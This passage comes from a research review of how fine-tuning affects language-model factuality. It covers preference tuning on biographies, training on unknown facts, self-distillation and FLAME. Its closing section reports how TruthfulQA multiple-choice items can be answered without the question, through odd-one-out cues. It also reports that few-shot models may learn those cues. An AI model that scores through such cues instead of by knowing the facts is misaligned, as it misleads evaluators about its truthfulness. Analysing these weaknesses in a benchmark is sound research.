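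To decide between them, the researchers counted shifted tokens. For each token of the tuned model's answer, they gave the original model the same prompt and preceding tokens, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. For example, if the tuned model writes that Duvall was born in San Diego and ranks "San" first, but the original model ranks it third, the token has shifted. Llama-2's explanations contained roughly a third as many shifted tokens as its biographies, which the researchers took as evidence for under-alignment.

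This is plausible for open explanations, because their score also changed less than the biography score. But the researchers counted tokens only for Llama-2's biographies and explanations, and both scores improved. They did not count tokens for short facts or Llama-3's false-premise questions, where the losses that need explaining occurred. A drop in accuracy from 83% to 47% clearly reflects a large change in a model's behaviour.

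The count of shifted tokens can also miss large changes. When asked about Einstein's 1922 prize, the original model might begin by correcting the year, while the tuned model might begin by describing the prize-winning work. Given the tuned model's opening words, the original model would probably continue in the same way, so a completely different answer may contain only one or two shifted tokens, and those few changes can still be harmful.

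Another experiment in the paper counts against under-alignment. When the researchers trained Llama-2 on more biography pairs, its score on short facts dropped sharply, while its scores on biographies and explanations soon levelled off. If the model had learned too little from the pairs, adding more should have helped.

Where scores fell, it is at least as likely that the model learned a harmful habit. The training prompts all asked for a biography of a real person, so the model had no reason to question a request and may have learned to start listing facts at once. That would explain Llama-3's losses on false premises but not Llama-2's gains, so it can't be the whole explanation. Counting the answers that changed from right to wrong on each test, and reading a sample of them, would be more informative than counting tokens.

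### Pairs about facts the model half knows

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose assumes that whole biographies are too coarse a signal, since the label on a pair doesn't show which claims are false. They therefore add pairs about single facts, which they make in three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the biographies in the existing pairs into short statements with one fact each.
2. The model judges each statement true or false several times, at a temperature that makes its verdicts vary.
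3. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, a right one becomes the preferred answer and a wrong one the rejected answer.

The researchers dropped facts that the model always or never judged correctly. This left 2,063 atomic preferences per model, which they mixed with the biography pairs. As a control, they instead added TriviaQA questions about the same famous people, again keeping only those the model sometimes, but not always, answered correctly. The table shows results averaged across the five algorithms.

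| Training pairs | Biographies | Open explanations | False premises | Short facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, untuned | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| Biographies only | 86.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 64.6% |
| Biographies and trivia | 87.1% | 63.4% | 23.0% | 71.8% |
| Biographies and atomic | 87.9% | 64.9% | 35.9% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3, untuned | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Biographies only | 88.4% | 70.4% | 63.0% | 67.7% |
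| Biographies and trivia | 88.7% | 68.7% | 54.8% | 80.2% |
| Biographies and atomic | 87.7% | 67.7% | 84.7% | 76.6% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 3.45%, which is close to the 3.4 points by which the models with atomic preferences beat the untuned ones. They beat the models tuned only on biographies by an average of 4.1 points, with a gain of 6.8 for Llama-3 and 1.4 for Llama-2. Most of Llama-3's gain undoes damage from the biography training. Its final average is only 1 point above the untuned model's, and its open explanations are slightly less accurate than the untuned model's.

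For Llama-3, each addition helped most on the test it resembled. Trivia pairs raised the short-fact score by 12.5 points over biographies alone and lowered the false-premise score by about 8. Atomic pairs, which train the model to judge whether a statement is true, raised the false-premise score by 21.8 points. That looks more like further training for a particular format than a general awareness of facts. A model that objected to everything would also score well on a test made up entirely of false premises. Llama-3 can't be objecting to everything, since its short-fact score improved too, but questions with true premises would show whether it now objects too often.

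Some table entries may be wrong, because two sets of three figures each appear twice, identical to two decimal places, under different models or algorithms. Any errors probably have little effect on the averages.

A later paper by other researchers, *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), also builds pairs from single facts, but selects them by how well the facts agree across several sampled answers, with no outside source. It reports a gain of 1.95 points over a supervised baseline on biographies and LongFact, but both test long answers.

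### Short questions from many subjects

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, left biographies out of the training. They built FactualBench, a set of 181,176 short questions in Chinese, such as who directed a certain film or what year a certain war began. GPT-4 wrote the questions, each with one correct and three wrong answers, from popular entries in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. The questions cover 20 subjects, from medicine to slang, plus a catch-all category. None of the 3,462 test questions comes from the same entry as a training question.

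The training uses the model's own answers. The model answers each question eight times at a high temperature, and a verifier compares the answers with the correct one. DPO then trains on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so it can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The method resembles atomic preferences in this respect. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave both right and wrong answers to 11,485 of the 24,000 questions, which produced 85,041 pairs.

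Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt three earlier methods that train on open-ended questions. One of them, from Tian and colleagues, tunes a model on biographies scored against Wikipedia. The table shows the changes in points for Tian's method and Zhang's.

| Benchmark | Qwen2, biographies | Qwen2, short questions | Baichuan1, biographies | Baichuan1, short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench | 0.0 | +2.5 | +2.2 | +9.1 |
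| TruthfulQA | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +3.6 |
| HalluQA, Chinese trick questions | +4.0 | +3.3 | −1.1 | +6.4 |
| CMMLU, Chinese multiple choice | −0.7 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| HaluEval, spotting hallucinations | −1.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| AlignBench, general skills (out of 100) | −2.0 | +2.7 | −7.4 | +2.7 |

On a seventh benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge preferred the model trained on short questions over the original in 58% of comparisons for Qwen2 and 55% for Baichuan1.

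Training on short questions improved every score for both models. Some of the gains are too small to mean much alone, and Qwen2's gain on TruthfulQA was only 14 questions. FactualBench is also the in-domain test for this method. On the other four factual benchmarks, the average gain was 2.0 points for Qwen2 and 2.9 for Baichuan1, compared with 0.9 and 0.3 for biography tuning. Training on short questions transferred better, but biography tuning did little harm to factual accuracy on these benchmarks. Its worst result was on Baichuan1's general skills.

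Biography tuning still worked better on biographies. Across 100 celebrities, it raised Qwen2's FActScore from 50.8% to 57.1%, while training on the broader set of short questions raised it to 53.4%. That set included no requests for biographies, but training on it produced about 40% of the gain from biography tuning.

#### Recall or willingness to guess

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2 each of 500 test questions eight times, before and after training. Before training, it answered 213 of them correctly some of the time, and its average accuracy on these rose from 49.7% to 53.4%. On the 160 it had never answered correctly, accuracy rose from zero to 3.4%. Much of that second change may be chance, because a model with a small probability of answering correctly will often fail all eight times and succeed on a later attempt. The results suggest that training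 made the model somewhat better at stating facts it could already sometimes state, and added few new ones.

The results by subject also suggest that the gains did not come from memorising the training facts, since such gains should have been largest in the subjects with the most training questions. After training on the full dataset, Baichuan1's accuracy on film and entertainment, which had 54,489 training questions, stayed at 24.9%. Its accuracy on high technology, which had only 310, rose from 59.3% to 72.7%. These figures are imprecise because each subject had 150 to 200 test questions.

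The verifier counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so training also encourages the model to guess. This hardly matters on FactualBench, where only about 1% of answers were evasive. It could matter on SimpleQA, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 2.3% to 5.9%. If the model had been declining many of these questions, part of the gain may come from attempting more of them, and false answers may have increased too. The paper reports only the share of correct answers, so readers can't check this.

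#### DoLa and ITI on the same tests

On the same Llama model, training on the short questions raised FactualBench accuracy from 33.9% to 43.0%, while two general methods, DoLa and ITI, lowered it to 32.2% and 28.5%. Averaged over the six benchmarks in the table, the changes were +4.4 points for the training, +0.3 for DoLa and −6.8 for ITI. ITI's average is low mainly because its HaluEval score dropped from 65.5% to 24.0%. HaluEval counts any reply without a recognisable yes or no as wrong, so ITI may have damaged the format of the answers more than the judgements in them. On biographies, the training raised the score by 3.0 points, DoLa by 1.8 and ITI by 0.4.

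These models are all small. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the effect on larger and stronger models is unclear, and the later version adds no such models.

### Whose answers the model learns from

Correct answers can be poor training data if they don't come from the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues varied the source of the answers to the FactualBench training questions and measured the average change across the same six benchmarks. They trained Qwen2 on 24,000 questions and Baichuan1 on the full set.

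| Training answers | Qwen2 | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, both answers from the model itself | +2.2 | +5.0 |
| DPO, both answers written by GPT-4 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| DPO, GPT-4's answer preferred to the model's own | – | −21.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, model's own correct answers | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4's correct answers | −23.2 | −10.2 |

In the third row, Baichuan1 was trained to prefer answers from GPT-4's answer key over its own wrong answers, and its accuracy on FactualBench fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. GPT-4's answers were short and plain, unlike Baichuan1's, so the model apparently learned to distinguish the two groups by style rather than by factual accuracy. That shortcut mostly disappears when both answers come from the same model.

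This is over-alignment as Yuan and colleagues describe it, and the change is clearly large enough to matter. The comparison is imperfect because the runs on the model's own answers used only questions the model partly knew, while the runs on GPT-4's answers used all the questions. That can't explain the difference between the second and third rows, since both cover the full question set.

However, training a model on its own answers is not enough to produce transfer. Yuan and colleagues also trained each model on biographies it had written, and Llama-3 still did much worse on questions with false premises.

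### A trained system message

Training fewer of a model's parameters may also help the effect transfer to other tasks. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, applying their SynTra method to two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna. The hallucinations they studied are faithfulness errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about factuality.

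In the artificial training task, the model receives a list of random names and has to return, for example, the first five that start with E. A name that isn't on the list is a hallucination, which a program can easily detect. The researchers trained on 100,000 such lists in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned all the model's weights. In the other, they kept the weights fixed and trained only a string of numbers placed after the system message, the standing instruction that comes before a user's prompt. These numbers act like extra words, but training can change them gradually.

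The task has a misleading pattern built in. Correct answers are always a single line of names, so a model can learn that line breaks go with hallucination. On a real task, it may then write "The items are:" and stop. To counter such habits, some runs added 50,000 ordinary reading-comprehension prompts and penalised any departure from the original model's output on them. With equal weights, the loss is

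loss = ½ × (loss on the names task) + ½ × (difference from the original model on ordinary prompts)

Jones and colleagues tested the resulting models on 1,000 search queries with retrieved passages, 852 questions about meeting transcripts and 207 clinical reports based on doctor-patient conversations. An answer counted as hallucinated if GPT-4 found any unsupported content in it. The table gives the average hallucination rate over the three tasks.

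| What the training adjusted | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| All weights, names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| All weights, names and ordinary prompts | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, names and ordinary prompts | 18.3% | 33.4% |

All four versions hallucinated less on the names task, where full fine-tuning did best. On the realistic tasks, full fine-tuning made Orca worse and the system message made it better, though most of this gain came from the clinical reports, where the hallucination rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. For Vicuna, the two methods performed about the same when the ordinary prompts were included, and both made it much worse without them. Tuning only a few parameters therefore did not reliably prevent harm, and including the ordinary prompts mattered at least as much.

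The ranking is less clear on a second measure, which counts medical terms and other named items in the clinical reports that did not appear in the conversation. Full fine-tuning with ordinary prompts removed 37% of Orca's unsupported items, while the system message removed 19%. But fine-tuning also removed 12% of the supported items, compared with 1% for the system message. Vicuna, fully fine-tuned on names alone, lost 99% of its supported items, so its reports avoided errors largely by leaving information out.

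*One SPACE to Rule Them All* reports that interventions against factuality errors often increase faithfulness errors, and vice versa, so the same method may not make a model more truthful about the world.

### Features that go with transfer

The evidence is strongest for training on the model's own outputs, because Zhang and colleagues changed the source of the answers while keeping the training method and question pool the same. Jones and colleagues likewise tested the number of adjustable parameters directly, but only for faithfulness, and the benefit was clear on just one of two models. They also showed that ordinary prompts can protect a model from picking up habits from a narrow task.

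The benefit of training on many subjects is an inference. FactualBench covers many subjects and the biography data covers one, but the two also differ in answer length, language and how a checker scores the answers. None of these studies compared a model trained on a single FactualBench subject with a copy trained on an equal number of questions from all its subjects.

The evidence for using short, checkable answers is mixed. They make it easier to label a pair correctly, but the trivia questions in Yuan and colleagues' control also had short, checkable answers, and adding them made both models worse on false premises. The labels don't need to be especially accurate either. GPT-4 rechecked 20,000 of Qwen2's training pairs and rated the preferred answer better in only 46% of them, the two answers equally good or bad in half, and the order wrong in 4%. In a separate comparison of three sets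 of 10,000 pairs, Qwen2 gained 1.2 points with the most accurate labels and 0.3 with the least accurate.

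## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on questions the models could already answer some of the time. Most fine-tuning data, whether from a company's manuals or from human experts, also includes facts the model has never learned. Training can teach the model many of those facts, but it can also make the model worse at questions it used to get right.

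### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this effect with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. They used questions from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. Before fine-tuning the model, they asked it each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

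| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

"Unknown" facts are those the model failed to output in 170 attempts, including any it may have stored but can't retrieve. Fine-tuning did not make these facts retrievable. None of the models the researchers checked by category answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

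The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of the same size, varying the share of facts the model did not know from 0 to 100%. The test questions covered different facts of the same 12 kinds, so training could help only by improving the model's use of what it already knew.

### Slow learning and late damage

The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when it could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of the training set made almost no difference to accuracy.

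After 50 epochs the model reproduced every training answer, but its test accuracy had fallen. When half the training facts were unknown to the model, test accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results from all their training sets:

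accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones should score 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, it should score 36.4%. Both predictions are about 2 points too low, but the predicted drop of 4 points matches the actual drop.

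The damage also extended to seven relations that did not appear in training, for which the same formula had coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it more likely to name the wrong founder of a company.

Training only on "maybe known" facts gave a higher peak accuracy (43.6%) than training only on highly known ones (40.5%), mostly because the model got better at other facts it half knew. This fits the results from preference pairs built on half-known facts.

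Another remedy was to replace the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With the half-and-half mix, the model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 without the replacement. Accuracy on the answered questions was also 61.8% after 50 epochs.

These results come from one model and short factual questions. They suggest that stopping training when accuracy peaks avoids most of the harm, although a model trained on many tasks at once may have no single best stopping point.

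### A guessing habit, a full memory or interference

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model less accurate. The first is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every training question, so it learns to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because the harm spread to unrelated questions. The second is that a model's weights have limited capacity, so new facts replace old ones. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact distorts stored facts about similar things.

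*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for which the three accounts predict different results. The researchers invented places and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to say which country each one is in. Some places had names like Bergadena, made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. In both cases the answers were real countries, the training procedure was the same, and the model learned all the new facts.

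Training on a million made-up places with name-like labels lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random labels lowered it by only 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand to a million. These results fit neither a general guessing habit nor a full memory as the cause. A guessing habit should do equal damage with both kinds of label, and a full memory should do more damage as the number of facts grows, whatever the labels look like.

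The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name with random characters. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts. Similarity is the cosine, measured before fine-tuning, between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and those for real cities. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
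|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a set of links between a vector *k* for each subject and a vector *u* for each answer. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of answer *y* for Milan by

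change = η × [*u*(*y*) · (*u*(Greece) − *ū*)] × [*k*(Bergadena) · *k*(Milan)]

Here η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. If the vectors for Bergadena and Milan point in similar directions, the step also raises the score of Greece for Milan. After enough such steps, a wrong country can score higher than Italy. Facts whose correct answer has only a small lead over the alternatives should be lost first. This matches the results for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where "maybe known" facts lost 18 to 19 points and highly known ones lost 11 to 12.

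The formula does not yet explain the size of the effect. Under it, the risk grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. This product is at least 200,000 for a million random labels with a similarity of 0.45, and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The random labels should therefore do much more harm, but they did less. The overlap that matters may be smaller than these similarities suggest, and the researchers describe their account as qualitative.

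Interference is still the best supported of the three explanations for this experiment. The results count strongly against a full memory and against a habit of guessing on every question. They don't exclude a narrower habit of guessing whenever a name looks like a town. A model with that habit would guess about Milan more readily after training on Bergadena than on Loc_fcfb46ee. The invented facts also covered only one relation, so the experiment doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage on other relations. Kaplan and colleagues note that more than one explanation could be true.

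### Learning new facts without losing old ones

In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same small model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

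They tried two remedies. In self-distillation, the model first trains for one epoch on known facts only. The researchers save a frozen copy at that point, then continue training on all the facts with

loss = (ordinary loss on the training answers) + λ × KL(copy's predictions, model's predictions)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is 1. The second term penalises unnecessary changes to the model's predictions. The other remedy is to freeze part of the model. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The researchers updated only the attention heads.

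| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention part only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Freezing protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is useful if a developer only wants to teach a format. It is also hard to get right, because in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention part still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one component of it.

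Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones, and it also worked on the larger models. Four methods that limit how much the weights change, instead of how much the predictions change, did worse. At settings where the model still learned most of the new facts, none of them kept accuracy on the old facts above 83.4%.

Avoiding unknown facts altogether can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 16% to below 5%. Training on easy facts may teach a model to rely on its first answer, which is always wrong for weakly known facts.

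Fine-tuning the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, did much less damage. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The paper gives the loss from ordinary fine-tuning as 7.4 points, but measures it from the highest score in any run. Measured from the model's starting accuracy, the loss was about 2.6 points.

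### Training answers that match the model's knowledge

Other researchers change the training answers instead of the training method. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once using retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned the model on these biographies and tested it, without documents, on 183 other people.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | FActScore |
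|---|---|
| None, with five example biographies in the prompt | 39.1% |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9% |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% |
| DPO, more accurate biography preferred, both from memory | 41.6% |
| DPO, biography with documents preferred to one from memory | 23.5% |

The documents made the biographies much more accurate, but training on those biographies made the model less accurate. The difference is about 2 points with SFT, which could be chance, and 18 points with DPO. Lin, Gao and colleagues conclude that the documents introduced facts unknown to the model. The DPO result could also be explained by the model learning to tell the two kinds of biography apart by style, as Baichuan1 apparently did with GPT-4's answers.

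The full method, also called FLAME, applies this lesson to general instructions. A model first sorts the instructions by whether they call for facts. The pretrained model generates the training answers for those that do, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. People write the answers for the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In a later DPO stage, some preference pairs reward helpfulness and others reward factual accuracy.

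On Llama-2-70B, ordinary training in both stages gave a biography score of 42.3%, and FLAME gave 47.9%. On general instructions, a judge preferred FLAME's answers in 51.2% of comparisons, so the gain did not make the model less helpful. But the pretrained model scored 53.1% with five example biographies in the prompt, more than any fine-tuned version. Part of the reason is that its biographies were shorter, with about 29 claims compared with about 54 in FLAME's. On TruthfulQA's MC1, ordinary training and FLAME both scored 30.5%.

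#### Removing claims the model can't recall

The model's own answers used in *FLAME* can still contain mistakes. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared FLAME with three methods that check individual claims, using Qwen3-4B and 3,468 general instructions with human answers. UNIT, an earlier method, removes claims that the pretrained model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, one of the paper's new methods, keeps only the claims in the model's answers that Wikipedia supports.

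Recall Rewrite, their main proposal, tests each claim in a human answer:

1. Another model writes five questions about the claim.
2. The pretrained model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one.
4. The other model rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

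The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model for 500 biographies. The number of unsupported claims below is an estimate from the other columns.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
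| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest accuracy, but the model refused half of the requests and gave half as many correct claims. Its FActScore rose from 34.1% to 76.4% largely because this version of the measure counts every refusal as fully supported. UNIT had the better trade-off for anyone who wants an answer, because it cut unsupported claims by about a third with almost no loss of supported ones. FLAME did not help in this comparison, which tested only its SFT stage.

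In another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training answers that relied on knowledge. Every version of the training set had the same prompts for its 1,777 answers and the same 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

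Accuracy hardly changed as the share of unknown claims in the training answers fell from 50% towards zero, unlike the steady relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. Accuracy and the number of refusals rose only when there were no unknown claims. This is probably because refusals are a clear signal only if the model never sees confident answers about things it doesn't know. Interference does not predict this pattern, so the behavioural explanation probably accounts for part of the problem in long answers.

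### Storing facts versus becoming more reliable

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, tried to separate the facts in the training data from the skill of answering. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. If θ is the original model, K the knowledge adapter and S the skill adapter, the steps are:

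1. Train K so that θ + K can state the facts that the training answers will need.
2. Freeze K and train S so that θ + K + S gives good answers.
3. Discard K and use θ + S.

Since K already contains the facts in step 2, training should not teach S to invent them. For biographies, the researchers made five versions of each of 397 fictional people, with a different selection of facts in each version. The correct answer depended on which version of K was in place, so S had to learn to use the facts in that version.

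When Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on fictional people with the knowledge adapter, 45.3% of the claims in its biographies of real people were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. Its answers were also shorter, with about 16 claims instead of 21, so the number of correct claims per biography stayed at roughly 7 while the number of false ones fell from 14 to 9. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same fictional people, without the adapter, gave only 15.4% correct claims. The gain was much smaller on PopQA's short questions, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.9%.

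The skill also carried over to another subject. An adapter trained on fictional medical entries scored 44.1% on biographies, close to the 45.3% scored by the adapter trained on biographies. For short questions, Liu and colleagues checked whether the skill adapter had accidentally learned the fictional facts. It correctly answered 4.0% of the questions about those facts, about the same as a model that had not been trained on them (3.9%), while a model fine-tuned on them in the ordinary way correctly answered 58.0%.

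Storing the facts a test asks about and making a model more reliable about facts in general are therefore separate effects of training. Prereq-Tune improved reliability without storing the new facts. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning stored 95% of the new facts, but accuracy on old ones fell by about 15 points from its peak. A developer who tested that model only on the new facts would see a huge improvement and miss the drop in accuracy on the old ones.

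### Models adapted to a specialised field

A high score on the trained facts may not mean that a model can use them. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. GPT-4 rated about 80% of the model's answers to test questions correct. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and the researchers also compared each answer with the answer to the most similar training question, so the model could have earned much of that score by repeating its training answers.

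They then tested 39 function and parameter names from the library. Of these, 23 reveal what the function or parameter does, such as add_data, and 16 are less obvious. Each name had to pass one test to reach the next.

| Names | Total | Model described it correctly | Model named it from a description | Model chose it from similar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 23 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Less obvious | 16 | 3 | 0 | – |

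The model seems to have inferred most of its correct descriptions from the names. The 0% retrieval for less obvious names is based on only three items, but the 3 correct descriptions out of 16 also suggest that the model learned little. It may have had too little training, since it trained for only four epochs with a small adapter and new facts are slow to learn. The researchers did not run the tests on the original model, so the results show that the fine-tuned model failed to learn the library, but not that fine-tuning made it hallucinate more.

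Specialised training can also make a model repeat memorised details where they don't belong. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing and had it summarise 240 financial texts. The share of summaries with an invented sum of money rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. Adding financial questions and calculation exercises to the training raised the share to 90.8% (98% in the abstract). The same amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. These are faithfulness errors and only indirect evidence about factuality, but they show how strongly a narrow training set can affect what a model writes.

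Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, which covers five fields, from engineering to the humanities. They asked 18 models to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then list references. Seven of the models were science-tuned versions of general ones, and the table compares each with its general counterpart. "Supported" is the score for claims backed by a survey paper on the concept, and "references" is a score for citing publications that exist.

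| Science-tuned model | Supported, general → tuned | References, general → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| S1-Base 8B | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.37 → 0.23 |

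All seven science-tuned models got worse at citing real publications. The results for claims were less consistent. Two families lost 5 to 7 points, SciTulu did not change, and OpenScholar lost 2 points but gained 2.5 when the researchers checked its claims against web pages instead.

The results on references are more trustworthy than those on claims. A manual check of 115 references agreed with the automatic verdict 90% of the time. On claims, human judges and the survey-paper measure agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models also differed in their training methods and data, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not measure which facts were new to each model. Training on unknown facts may have caused the decline, but a narrower mix of tasks or lower-quality training data could also have caused it.

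## What the wording of TruthfulQA answers gives away

A model can also score higher on a truthfulness test by learning what the accepted answers look like, without learning new facts or recalling known ones better. This is fairly easy on TruthfulQA, because its true answers often deny a myth, and a model could learn to do that from a few dozen examples.

### Picking the odd one out

The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025) in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple tricks can answer many of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions with the question hidden. One item asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. In shortened form, its options are:

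1. Nothing happens.
2. You fall in the lake.
3. You die.
4. You fall in love with yourself.
5. You fall in the lake (worded differently).
6. You drown.

Only one option can be correct, which rules out options 2 and 5 because they mean the same thing. It also rules out option 6, because anyone who drowns also dies, so option 3 would be correct too. In two of the remaining three options, something happens. The odd one out, "nothing happens", is the right answer.

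Turner tried both tricks on 256 questions. A decision tree then kept whichever trick left fewer options and guessed among those.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Ruling out options that imply another option, then guessing | 57.1% |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Decision tree, in theory | 79.6% |
| Decision tree, run by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6% |
| Best model score as of November 2024 | 80.8% |

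The 79.6% depends on Turner's own labels for which trick works on which question, and Turner later said it may be slightly too high. The 66.6% comes from a working version in which Gemini applied the tricks without seeing the question. Factual knowledge may still have raised that score, because the options often repeat the question's subject and Gemini could have recognised a true statement while looking for the odd one out.

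Turner also warned that cues like these make the dataset less suitable for few-shot prompts and fine-tuning, because a model can learn them from the examples. With 256 examples in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5%, almost 15 points above the best score in the table. This is consistent with the model learning the cues, but the examples could also have helped in other ways.

The odd-one-out trick only works if the model sees all the options together, so it can't explain gains measured with the original scoring.

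#### The authors' reply

The TruthfulQA team responded with a binary-choice version, which pairs each correct answer with a single false one. They chose the false answers by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in length and format. Nearly all the models they compared on both versions did better with two options than with the longer lists, which the team took as a sign that models had not made much use of the extra options.

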